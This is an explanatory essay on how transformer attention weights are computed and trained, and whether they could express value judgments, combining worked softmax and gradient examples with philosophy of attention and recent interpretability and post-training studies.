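# Can attention weights carry value judgments, and how could they be inspected?

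## How attention selects what a model reads

Attention moves information from one part of a text to another inside a transformer, the type of neural network underneath chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token, it computes numerical weights for that token and the ones before it, which determine how much each contributes to what the model computes next. Anyone with access to the model's internals can print out these weights. It is much less clear whether a token can get weight because it is good, bad or morally serious, and not only because it helps to predict the next word. People may assume that the weights measure importance in this stronger sense because of the name "attention".

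Attention is older than the transformer. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (Brauwers and Frasincar, 2022) traces it to computer vision, where researchers wanted to save computation by having a model process only selected regions of an image. It then spread through machine translation, where researchers added it to recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which drops the recurrence and uses only attention to connect the words of a sentence.

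### One head, one step

Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (a vector) that holds what the model has computed at that position so far. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, the list is 512 numbers long. It initially encodes the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers, which are repeated blocks of computation, then revises it a little at a time. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part works on each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

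The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the 2017 model. Suppose one head is processing "her" in the headline "Lawyer loses her case", where each word is one token. The example is realistic, since *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) mentions heads that link "her" to "lawyer", but the numbers below are made up. The head can draw on "Lawyer", "loses" and "her" itself, but not on "case", because a model that generates text from left to right blocks off all later tokens. Otherwise it could look up the word it has to predict.

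The head first multiplies the hidden state at "her" by a learned matrix, which gives a shorter vector, the query. It multiplies the hidden state of each of the three available tokens by a second learned matrix to get a key, and by a third to get a value vector. The query stands for what this position looks for, the key for what a token offers for matching, and the value vector for what the head will copy from the token if it reads it. ("Looks for" and "reads" are the field's shorthand for multiplications of this kind and imply no awareness.)

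Next the head compares the query with each key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The more the two vectors point in the same direction, the larger the sum. The head then divides each sum by the square root of the number of entries in the key to get the attention score. The 2017 model's keys have 64 entries, so the divisor is 8.

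Finally, the softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

| Token | Dot product | Attention score | e to the power of the score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 16 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| loses | 8 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| her | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The head now adds up the three value vectors in these proportions. If each vector were only two numbers long, say (1, 0) for "Lawyer", (0, 1) for "loses" and (1, 1) for "her", the sum would be (0.76, 0.33), which comes mostly from "Lawyer". A fourth learned matrix converts this sum back to the full length of the hidden state, and the model adds the result to the hidden state at "her". That position now carries some information about the lawyer, which later layers can use.

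Vaswani and colleagues write the whole procedure, up to the fourth matrix, in one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and value vectors of all positions, and d_k is the length of a key. "Attention Is All You Need" divides by √d_k to keep the dot products from growing too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so for keys of 64 numbers a typical dot product lies about 8 away from zero. Softmax turns gaps of that size into extreme weights. With the undivided scores of 16, 8 and 0, it would give "Lawyer" more than 99.9 per cent of the weight. At such extremes a small change in the scores hardly changes the weights, so training, which works by following the effect of small changes, gets almost no signal.

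Current models use variants of this design. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists grouped query attention in Llama 3 and multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V3. Both change how the model produces and stores keys and value vectors but keep the scoring and the softmax.

### What the softmax forces

Whatever the model has learned, the formula ensures that the weights from one position add up to one and that none are negative, since e raised to any power is positive. These constraints limit what a weight could represent.

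An attention weight is a share, so it doesn't show how large a token's score is. Scores of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0, because only the gaps between scores matter. A token's weight can also fall without any change in the token. If the score of "her" rises from 0 to 2 and the other two scores stay the same, the weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. "Lawyer" loses more than a third of its share, although its own score is still 2. Anyone reading the weights as appraisals would have to treat them as comparisons among the tokens in that particular text.

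Attention weights cannot be negative, so a head cannot use them to count a token against something. It can only give the token a weight close to zero, which amounts to ignoring it. If a word makes some continuation less likely, the negative effect has to come from elsewhere, such as the content that the head copies. A head's weights also have to add up to one, even when no token in the text matches its query. This is one common explanation for attention sinks, which are tokens (often the first in the text) that receive a lot of weight but contribute little.

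### Two things called "weights"

Engineers also use the word "weights" for a model's parameters, the learned numbers in its matrices. Training sets these parameters, and afterwards they stay the same for every text the model processes. Attention weights differ from one text to the next because the model computes them as it processes each text.

Each attention head in the 2017 model has one 512-by-64 matrix that makes its queries and another that makes its keys. Together they contain 65,536 fixed numbers, which determine how the head scores any pair of hidden states. When a text of 1,000 tokens is processed from left to right, the same head produces about half a million attention weights, and it produces a new set for each text. If a head has a relevance function, meaning a learned rule that scores inputs by how much they should influence what follows, the rule is in the fixed matrices, and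 the attention weights are its output for one text. A picture of those weights, with thick lines running from "her" to "Lawyer", is therefore a single sample of the rule's behaviour. Many different rules could produce the same picture, such as one that favours nouns, people or the first word.

A head's fixed matrices contain its whole rule for selecting what to read only in the first layer. In later layers, the head scores hidden states to which earlier layers have already added information. A head in the twentieth layer may respond to something about "loses" that the previous nineteen layers added and that the word alone does not contain. Any sensitivity to something as abstract as cruelty or fairness would most plausibly come from this added information, which also makes the rule harder to work out from the parameters.

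### Where a head looks and what it takes

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the four matrices of a head form two pairs, each of which acts as a single product. The query-key part (the "QK circuit") is the product of the query and key matrices. It alone turns hidden states into scores, so it determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value part (the "OV circuit") is the product of the value and output matrices, and it determines what the head takes from a token and writes into the hidden state at the reading position.

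Where attention looks and what it copies can be studied separately. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment that involves running a model twice, recording every attention weight on the first run and forcing those weights back in on the second. This fixes where the model looks and leaves only the copying. In their simplified models, which have attention layers but no feed-forward layers, the output is then a linear function of the input tokens, which makes the model about as easy to interpret as a neural network can be.

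A head's query-key and output-value parts work separately, which can cause errors. In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that help complete set phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The query-key part makes "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the output-value part then raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay". But the output-value part has no information about which word attended to "keep", so the same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

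The split between where a head attends and what it copies matters for the question of values, because evidence about one does not settle the other. Two heads might give the word "poison" the same large weight, while one copies forward something like "danger, refuse" and the other copies forward only that the word is a noun. A head might also spread its weight by position alone and still copy morally loaded content.

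The "value" in "value vector" comes from look-up tables, in which each key has a value stored under it, and has nothing to do with what is good or worth caring about. A comma has a value vector just as the word "justice" does. In what follows, "value vector" always means the copied content, and "value" on its own has its ordinary evaluative sense.

### Tools for looking inside

Printing attention weights is the simplest way to inspect a head. Researchers have several other methods, including probes, which are simple classifiers they train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence describes a harm, from a model's hidden states. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

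A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the colour red or words of praise. The further the activity extends in that direction, the more strongly the thing is present. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time.

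Other methods interfere with the model. Ablation removes a component or holds its output constant, then measures what the model loses. Researchers can set a head's output to zero or replace it with its average over many texts. Kadem and Zheng note that using the average lowers the risk of pushing the model into a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching copies a component's activity from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. It works best with a minimal pair, two prompts that differ in only one respect, such as "The guard freed the prisoner" and "The guard beat the prisoner". If copying one head's output from the second run into the first moves the model's prediction most of the way towards the second run's prediction, that head carried much of the difference.

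Some comparisons are between the same model at two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token over a vast body of text. In post-training, developers train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards to shape how it behaves towards its users.

### Judgment or habit

If an attention weight measures importance, it measures importance for the model's task, which in pretraining is predicting the next token. Brauwers and Frasincar write that a weight directly shows how much one input matters to the problem at hand, compared with the other inputs. Experiments from 2019, reviewed by Kadem and Zheng, had already given reason to doubt that weights show even how much an input influences the output. Elhage and colleagues judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one of their one-layer models were mainly copying, which means they attend to earlier tokens that could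 plausibly come next and make those tokens more likely. A name that has appeared once in a text will often appear again, so copying it helps prediction regardless of the moral character of the person named.

However, nothing in the formula limits heads to such tricks. The query-key part can respond to any property that the hidden states encode in a form it can pick up. If they encode that an act was cruel, a head could in principle score tokens by cruelty. When a head gives one token more weight than another, the difference could therefore reflect a judgment of worth or a useful habit.

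## What it would mean for a weighting to express a value

A construction firm asks a language model to summarise, in one sentence, a one-page report on a scaffolding collapse at a bridge site. A worker broke his spine, and repairs will push the project £2 million over budget. Most of the page is about the money, with only one line about the injury. As the model writes, several of its attention heads give the words about the worker four times as much weight as the words about the budget, and the summary opens with the injury.

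The case is fictional, but the task is ordinary. Someone might say that the model treats the worker as more important than the money, which could mean any of four things, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | What it says about the summary | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | The weighting reflects choices by the people who picked the training data and the objective | Records of those choices, and a comparison with a model whose developers chose differently |
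| Sensitivity | The weighting responds to the harm the worker suffered | Weights that follow the severity of the harm while wording, position and predictability stay the same |
| Ranking | The model puts injuries above costs in general, and this ordering steers what it writes | The same ordering across many reports and settings, and different summaries when someone alters the weighting |
| Judgment | The model takes the injury to matter more, and does so for reasons | Weights that change when the reasons change, including reasons unlike any in training |

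### Choices that people made

The firm's model learned to summarise from examples that people selected. Financial newspapers would have provided thousands of summaries that lead with money, while a safety regulator's archive would have provided thousands that lead with injuries. People also chose the objective, which is the measure of error that training reduces. Training shapes the attention scores by reducing this error.

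Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), argues that nobody could make such choices without relying on values. Even a superhuman engineer, immune to self-interest and commercial pressure, could not build a value-free learning algorithm, she argues. She starts from the fact that data never single out one conclusion. Any collection of reports and summaries fits countless rules, such as "lead with the injury", "lead with the person" or "lead with whatever the third sentence describes". A learning system can settle on one only by using assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple rules.

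A defender of value-free algorithms could reply that engineers should admit only assumptions that help to find the truth. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, gave a well-known list of such virtues: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Johnson, who builds on the philosopher Helen Longino, doubts that anyone can keep the list free of social values. Engineers must justify preferring it to another list, and they will eventually have to appeal to what their program is for. A virtue like simplicity can also reflect the values of the society in which people apply it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. It was simpler to treat the male metabolism as standard. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the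 appropriate dose, and many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

Johnson also uses the argument from inductive risk, which Richard Rudner proposed in 1953 and Heather Douglas developed in 2000. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Tom Sterkenburg recounts Johnson's example of a program that detects human shapes. The program can be less accurate if it only switches on the office lights than if it steers a car.

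The accident report allows a worked version. Suppose the text leaves it unclear whether anyone was hurt, and the probability of an injury is p. Leaving out a real injury has a cost of C_omit, and reporting one that never happened has a cost of C_false. Mentioning the injury has the lower expected cost when

p × C_omit > (1 − p) × C_false, that is, when p > C_false / (C_false + C_omit).

If missing a real injury and reporting a false one are equally bad, the summary should mention the injury when its probability p is above 0.5. If missing it is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.1. Accident data can't supply this ratio. Someone has to decide how bad a missed injury is compared with a false alarm, and a developer who treats them as equal has also made that decision.

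The inheritance claim is too broad because it holds for every learned system. Sterkenburg, drawing on the philosopher Zina Ward, points out that values are part of the causal history of any machine-learning project, since somebody thought the project worth doing. He gives the example of a 1989 neural network that learned to read handwritten digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. Its developers had to judge that the problem was worth solving and that Buffalo's handwriting was representative enough. So the claim is true of both this zip-code reader and an attention head that tracks commas, though nobody would credit the zip-code reader with a view on what matters.

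Johnson makes a stronger claim than this causal point, because she sets aside the values behind the choice of a project and looks only at inference itself. Sterkenburg thinks she moves too quickly from missing evidence to social values. If Hume was right that nothing ultimately justifies reasoning from past to future cases, then moral and political values do not justify it either, and it does not follow that they make up for the missing evidence. He still accepts that engineers inevitably make non-epistemic judgments, meaning judgments about something other than truth, when they build a real system. He and Johnson therefore disagree more about the argument than about its conclusion, and both have people's values in mind. Sterkenburg explicitly discusses the choices of engineers and sets aside those of the algorithm, "whatever that might mean".

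The inheritance claim becomes informative when it is specific. For example, "This model leads with injuries because its developers trained it on a regulator's archive" could turn out to be false, and a second model trained on financial news would help test it.

### What does stand out and what ought to

The sensitivity claim is about the model itself. If it is true, the heads respond to the harm and not only to the statistical salience of the words. Statistical salience is a word's tendency to draw weight because of its frequency, rarity, position or usefulness for prediction.

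An example from the philosopher Lawrence Blum, retold in Sebastian Watzl's *The Ethics of Attention* (2022), shows that knowing about a harm is different from attending to it. John and Joan are on the subway, and both are aware of a woman carrying a heavy shopping bag. Her discomfort is salient to Joan but not particularly to John. Blum thinks this is a moral difference between them that their later actions don't fully capture. Two language models could differ in a similar way. Both might encode the broken spine in their hidden states, where a probe could detect it, while only one has attention heads that give it much weight when the model writes the summary.

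To test for sensitivity, a researcher could replace the broken spine with a torn jacket and see whether the weight drops. To separate the harm from the words that usually accompany it, the researcher could also check that the weight stays high when the report says only that the man "will not walk again". Pretraining rewards only prediction, so if a head responds to harm at all, it probably does so because harm helped to predict later words during training. "Beyond statistical salience" must therefore mean that the weight now follows the harm even in texts where the harm doesn't help to predict what comes next.

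Even a clear positive result would only describe what stands out to the model. It wouldn't settle what should stand out, because that depends on the standard. Watzl distinguishes three sources of norms for attention: prudential, moral and epistemic. A firm worried about bankruptcy has a prudential reason to look at the overrun first. Morally, the worker seems to come first. For epistemic reasons, an engineer who wants to understand the collapse should instead read the line about the scaffolding bolts. A researcher who reports that a model "attends to what matters" therefore has to say by which standard.

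Watzl also distinguishes norms about what a person attends to from norms about how they attend to it. His example is gratitude, which plausibly requires attending to what others have done for you. The philosopher Nicolas Bommarito imagines a teenager, influenced by Nietzsche, who attends to his parents' support but is not grateful because he takes it as proof of their weakness. The division between a head's query-key part and its output-value part is roughly parallel. A head could give the injured man most of its weight but copy forward little except "possible lawsuit". The summary might then read "Firm faces compensation claim after scaffolding collapse". Someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly conclude that the summary had treated the worker well.

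### When every statement is true

Making the model accurate may not avoid these questions, even if its training data describe the world correctly and its summaries contain no falsehoods. In *Prejudice as the Misattribution of Salience*, the philosopher Jessie Munton argues that prejudice can lie in how a person's information is organised. Someone may hold only true beliefs about a group and still be prejudiced, because certain facts about its members come to mind too readily and group membership plays too large a part in how that person's thoughts connect.

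Watzl makes a similar point with an example about hiring. An evaluator with an unconscious prejudice reads the weak parts of an outsider's CV closely and passes over the strong parts. With candidates from her own group, she does the opposite. Everything in her notes could be correct. Watzl says that people can criticise her attention for its results, since it will lead her to miss the best candidate. They might also criticise it regardless of the results. He draws on the philosopher Susanna Siegel's view that a pattern of attention can be irrational in itself when it rests on an irrational outlook.

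A summariser could do the same. Suppose it mentions that an injured worker was a migrant whenever the report blames the worker, and leaves this out whenever the report blames the firm. No single summary contains an error. The model may even have learned the pattern from true newspaper stories, in which case its weights match how often journalists mentioned migrant status in each kind of case. But that doesn't show whether they should have mentioned it, so accuracy isn't enough to establish that a weighting is good.

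The fault in the pattern also doesn't show that the model values anything. Watzl observes that the statues in a city's central squares direct everyone's attention to the great men of history, and that many people object to this as unjust. Their objection is serious even though a statue has no priorities. In the same way, people can criticise a weighting as unjust while denying that the system behind it makes evaluations.

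### A ranking that lasts

Watzl's theory of attention helps make the ranking claim precise. He holds that attention is the activity of regulating priority structures, which order the parts of a person's current mental life by their priority to that person. In the blog post *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl compares the mind to a newspaper whose stories are thoughts, perceptions and feelings. Attention is the arrangement that puts one story on the front page and another in the small print, rather than being another story itself.

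Priority structures are much like the softmax in that priority is relative, so one item can lose its place because another became more pressing. But the two differ in at least two ways. First, priority structures give an order but, Watzl thinks, probably no exact quantities, so it makes no sense to say that a person attends to the drums exactly twice as much as to the guitar. Attention weights do give ratios, and this precision can make them look more meaningful than they are. Second, a person has a single priority structure. Watzl grants that a mind could in principle have several unconnected ones, but he thinks it would lack the integration that attention is supposed to provide. In a transformer, one head may give more weight to the worker while another gives more weight to the budget. Describing the model's overall ranking therefore requires a rule for combining the heads, and the most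 natural candidate is their effect on the finished summary.

A weighting covers a single moment, whereas the claim that it expresses a ranking of values is about something more lasting. In *Salience and what matters* (2022), Sophie Archer separates the momentary evaluation that something matters in this situation from a person's standing view of what matters in general. She argues that standing views are fairly vague and become definite only when applied to a particular case. If an acquaintance is speaking at dinner while your partner sits silently beside you, the acquaintance will be more salient to you, even though you may still care about your partner more than anyone.

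A stable ranking therefore does not require stable weights. If an insurer asks the model what the repairs will cost, the worker should receive little weight, whatever the model's general ranking. Evidence of the ranking has to come from the pattern over many cases. For example, the weight on the injury might grow with its severity, exceed the weight on the overrun at roughly the same severity in different reports, and stay the same when the two sentences swap places or the worker is renamed.

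This flexibility could let a defender of the ranking claim explain away any awkward result as an effect of context. To prevent this, researchers can specify beforehand which changes should affect the ranking (the severity of the injury, the question asked) and which should not (the order of the sentences, the currency). The ranking also has to affect the output. If a researcher flattens the weights of the relevant heads and the summary still opens with the injury, those heads were not causing it to do so, even if their weights matched a moral ordering.

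Archer's distinction resembles the one between a model's lasting parameters and its attention weights, which change with each input. If a model has a standing ranking, it is in the parameters, and a single map of attention weights is a poor guide to it.

### Answering to reasons

People blame each other for what they fail to notice. Archer's cases include a listener who misses an obvious fallacy in a speech because he agrees with its conclusion, and a person on a blind date who is too taken with their date's looks to notice the date's rudeness to the waiter. This blame needs explaining because nobody can simply decide what to find salient. Archer argues that we control salience in the way we control belief. You cannot decide to believe that it is raining, but your belief is your own assessment of the question, and you can revise it as the evidence changes. Likewise, on her view, to find something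 salient in these cases is to evaluate it as mattering in the situation, typically in response to reasons, so others can ask you to reconsider that evaluation.

Some things stand out without any such evaluation. Archer borrows Watzl's example of a fire alarm that keeps intruding on your attention although you know it is only a test. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may be unable to ignore their unwashed hands even though they understand that unwashed hands don't matter. Archer leaves open whether the fire alarm is salient in a thin sense or not properly salient at all. Either way, your attention to the alarm would not be a judgment you had made. Attention sinks seem closer to the alarm than to the date's good looks.

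The fire alarm example suggests an experiment in which we add a last line to the accident report: "This was a safety drill, and the worker was a dummy." If the summary still opens with a man's broken spine, the injury merely stood out. If the summary no longer mentions an injury but the heads keep their large weights, the model handled the correction elsewhere, and the weights were not where any evaluation took place. The weights could also fall, as they should if they respond to reasons.

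A model that reads from left to right computes its hidden states for "broke his spine" before it reaches the correction, so the correction cannot change the keys of those tokens. It can still change the queries at the positions where the model writes the summary, or draw weight to its own words, which shrinks the injury's share even if the injury's attention score stays the same. If the correction were on the first line, it could change the keys as well.

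Falling weights would still be weak evidence of judgment, because the model may have learned only a word association, such as that injuries mentioned near "drill" seldom appear in summaries. A stronger test would vary the reasons widely and include some that the training data are unlikely to contain, such as a report stating that "broken spine" is this site's nickname for a damaged girder. The more such cases the model handles correctly, and the less similar they are on the surface, the harder it is to explain its weights as a set of word associations.

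Archer confines her account to salience at the level of the person, typically with conscious awareness, which makes it hard to apply to attention heads. Watzl considers the objection that attention is a set of brain mechanisms and that norms do not apply to mechanisms. He replies that the mechanisms make attending possible, but the person does the attending, just as a person sees by means of processes that do not themselves see. This reply depends on there being a person. An attention head is comparable to one of the mechanisms, so if anything in a transformer judges that the injury matters, it would have to be the model as a whole. Inspecting a head could show that it contributes to such a judgment, but not that the model makes one.

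### Valuing without needs

Some would reject the judgment claim whatever the experiments found, because they think that only a being with needs or interests can value anything. The philosopher Drew Johnson's needs-based account of attention, which he developed with human attention and digital media in mind, could support this objection. He argues that attention has the biological function of organising a creature's mental resources in ways that serve its needs, and that natural selection preserved attention because it does this. He distinguishes needs from desires, goals and tasks, and does not limit them to what survival requires. Applied to the accident report, his account implies that the model lacks something essential, because summarising the page is a task that the firm set, and the model needs neither the summary nor the worker's recovery.

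The objection has to be that a being for which nothing can go well or badly has no point of view from which the worker, or anything else, could matter. It cannot be that people value only what they need themselves, since someone may care about a glacier that will outlast her. If the objection is right, it rules out both judgment and a ranking in the sense of the model's own priorities. It does not affect the sensitivity claim, since a smoke detector responds to smoke without needing anything.

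Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, would reply that the objection focuses on the wrong thing. If the model's weighting tracks harm, keeps a steady order across contexts, changes in response to good reasons and guides what the model writes, they would say it plays the role of valuing, and they would doubt that a need could add anything. They can also draw on the theory of biological function. Ruth Millikan, whose work underlies much of that theory, allows that processes other than natural selection, including learning by reinforcement, can give something a function. Training keeps the changes to a model's parameters that reduce its errors or raise its rewards. An attention head that picks out injuries could therefore have that as its function, and it would malfunction when it missed one.

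This shows less than the functionalist wants, because something can have a function without having interests. A heart's function is to pump blood, which is good for the animal, but nothing matters to the heart. Similarly, the attention head's work might be good for the firm, the developer or the injured man, and it would still be unclear whether anything is good for the model. A functionalist can reply that interests are functional too, and that a system that kept itself running and pursued lasting goals of its own would have them. Whether a given model is such a system depends on how the whole model behaves over time, and attention weights from a one-sentence summary contain almost no evidence about that.

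## How training decides what gets attended to

Training, rather than explicit programming, determines which words an attention head attends to. It adjusts the head's query and key matrices in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of text. If a head gives weight to injuries, cruelty or a developer's wishes, it learned to do so through this process, so what its attention scores can represent depends on what the loss measures.

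### The correction to a single score

In "Lawyer loses her case", the model has to predict "case" when it reaches "her". The head in the earlier example gave "loses" a weight of 0.24. To adjust the head, the training procedure calculates how the loss would change if the score of "loses" were slightly higher.

The head's output at position i is

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

where a_ij is the attention weight on token j and v_j is that token's value vector. Let L be the loss and g_i its gradient at o_i, a list of numbers that give how fast the loss rises as each entry of the output increases. A small increase in a_ij alone would change the loss at the rate g_i·v_j. But no weight can change alone, because the weights have to add up to one. When the score s_ij rises, the softmax increases a_ij at the rate a_ij(1 − a_ij) and reduces the weight of every other token k at the rate a_ij a_ik. Multiplying each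 of these changes by its effect on the loss and adding up the results gives

∂L/∂s_ij = a_ij (g_i·v_j − Σ_k a_ik g_i·v_k) = a_ij g_i·(v_j − o_i).

The last step works because the output o_i is the weighted sum of the value vectors. The bracket v_j − o_i is the difference between token j's value vector and the head's current output. If giving token j more weight would lower the loss, the gradient with respect to its score is negative. Training moves against the gradient, so the score rises.

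In the earlier example, the value vector of "loses" was (0, 1) and the head's output was (0.76, 0.33), so subtracting the output from the value vector gives (−0.76, 0.67). If g_i is (0.2, −0.52), its dot product with this difference is about −0.5, and multiplying that by the weight of 0.24 gives a gradient of −0.12. The same calculation gives the gradients for the other two tokens.

| Token | Attention weight | g_i·(v_j − o_i) | Gradient | Score |
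|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.15 | falls |
| loses | 0.24 | −0.50 | −0.12 | rises |
| her | 0.09 | −0.30 | −0.03 | rises |

The three gradients always add up to zero because raising every score by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged. "Loses" can gain weight only if another word's weight falls, in this case that of "Lawyer".

Training can correct a score only by changing the query and key matrices, so a correction that makes "her" attend more to "loses" will also raise the scores of words with similar hidden states, such as "forfeits". As a result, corrections on individual texts add up to a general rule, and a head may give weight to a word even in a text where that word doesn't help.

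The gradient is proportional to the token's current weight. With a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.24, "loses" would have had a gradient of −0.0005, so a head is slow to learn about tokens it barely attends to. The gradient also depends on the value vector. If a head copies only grammatical information from "poison", training doesn't teach it to attend to the word because poison is dangerous, since attending to it more would add nothing about danger to the output. Training also changes the value vectors. The gradient for v_j is Σ_i a_ij g_i, so the tokens a head attends to most have the most influence on what it learns to copy. The query-key and output-value parts of a head therefore affect each other during training, although they work separately when the model runs.

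The formula has no term for importance or worth, so either can affect the scores only through g_i, which depends on the loss.

### Learning from the next word

In pretraining, the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A token's attention score therefore rises when attending to it helps predict the text.

In a story that reads "The mushroom was poisonous. Anna ate it, and by evening she", the word "poisonous" makes a continuation such as "was vomiting" more likely, so a head that attends to the word and copies something about danger lowers the loss. The word "brown" in its place would have helped much less. Training can increase the attention given to harms in this way because harms have consequences and writers report them. Later positions can use the hidden state at "she", so g_i also includes the effect on their losses,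 and a funeral described three pages later may add to the weight on "poisonous".

Pretraining does little to strengthen attention to harms that writers mention but don't dwell on. Suppose a ship's ledger lists dead sailors between barrels of flour and coils of rope. If the next entry is more cargo whether or not a sailor died, attending to the death doesn't improve the prediction. Pretraining can therefore teach a head which events people usually write more about, and these overlap with what people care about. But the loss is the same whether a head responds to harm or to a list of words, as long as it predicts the training text equally well.

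### Learning from rewards

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets a reward, R. A response's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average.

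GRPO includes two safeguards that keep the model from changing too much at once. Leaving those aside, the gradient for each token of a response is the one that pretraining would use if that response were the text to predict, multiplied by A. The gradient for an attention score becomes

A a_ij g_i·(v_j − o_i).

Suppose a model writes five summaries of the report on the scaffolding collapse, and the evaluator gives 1 to the summary that opens with the broken spine and 0 to the other four. The average is 0.2, so the advantages are 0.8 and −0.2. Suppose a head also attends to the word "spine" in all five cases, with the same numbers as before, which gave a gradient of −0.12. Multiplying by the advantage gives −0.096 for the rewarded summary, which raises the attention score, and +0.024 for each of the other four, which lowers it. These corrections cancel because attending to "spine" supported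 all five summaries equally. The attention score rises overall only if attending to the word supports the rewarded summary more than it supports the others.

Evaluators' preferences can therefore enter the scores. People choose the rewards, as they choose every objective. *DeepSeek-V3.2* lists rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language for reasoning tasks and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. For general tasks, another model grades each response against criteria specific to the prompt. DeepSeek combined all of this in one stage of reinforcement learning. Post-training was substantial, costing more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining.

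A grading rule that rewards concern for injured people could change the attention scores, but only indirectly. The reward applies to the whole response, with the same advantage for every token, and contains no information about which words of the prompt the model should have attended to. Training could increase the reward by changing the value vectors or the feed-forward layers instead, so we have to measure whether the preference changed the attention scores.

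### Training a model to put the developer first

Chatbots usually receive a system prompt with the developer's instructions, then the user's prompt. The two can conflict. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the system prompt tells the model to act as a sixth-grade teacher who never gives answers and only asks questions, and the user asks for the eight parts of speech.

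Chen and colleagues trained models to prioritise the system prompt over the user's prompt. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 twice, once for compliance with the system prompt and once for usefulness to the user. The training method, HIPO, maximises usefulness while requiring average compliance of at least 0.7. It uses a combined advantage, A_user + λA_sys, where λ sets how much weight the developer's instructions get relative to the user's interests. This weight rises when average compliance is below 0.7 and falls when it is above.

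On conflicting prompts, HIPO raised the compliance of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, from 0.56 to 0.70 and its usefulness from 0.26 to 0.47. Chen and colleagues then used 200 test prompts to compare the model's attention before and after training. They measured the weights at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and averaged them over heads that tend to give weight to much earlier tokens.

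| | Before training | After HIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attention on the system prompt | 82.22% | 82.72% |
| Attention on the user's prompt | 9.91% | 9.51% |

The shift is in the expected direction, and Chen and colleagues call it statistically significant, but it is only half a percentage point. They also caution that attention weights "do not constitute strict causal proofs".

Their test of Split-Softmax, an older method that directly increases attention to the system prompt while the model runs, supports this caution. On the same model and similar prompts, compliance reached only 0.57 and usefulness fell to 0.21. Increasing attention to the developer's instructions was evidently not enough to make the model follow them, so the small attention shift under HIPO may be a side effect of changes elsewhere.

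The attention comparison also leaves out a useful control, the version of the model that Chen and colleagues trained for usefulness alone, whose compliance on conflicting prompts fell to 0.49. If attention in that version had also moved towards the system prompt, the trained ranking could not explain the shift. The high starting share of 82 per cent is also hard to interpret, because the system prompt comes at the beginning of the text, where attention sinks often are, and the selected heads attend far back. Much of that share may therefore have little to do with instructions.

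### Removing attention to four tokens

Experiments that change attention give better evidence of what it does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3 models that can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. To make them answer directly, the software ends the prompt with an empty reasoning block, which consists of four tokens that open and close a space for reasoning.

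Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train three sizes of the model on mathematics problems in direct-answer mode, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The largest, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17 to 43 per cent on 90 competition problems. Its responses grew from about 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" became ten times as frequent. Its internal activity moved more than halfway towards that of its reasoning mode.

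The four tokens of the empty block can affect the response only through attention. In the original model, before reinforcement learning, about 90 per cent of the heads gave the block less than 1 per cent of their attention, and only seven gave it 10 per cent or more. Zhu and colleagues set the attention scores from the response to the block so low that the block's weights became zero, and the softmax spread the attention over the other tokens. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the model's normal direct-answer state and 1 is its reasoning mode. Doing this in the 5 per cent of heads that attended most to the block moved the model to 0.78, compared with 0.03 for a random 5 per cent.

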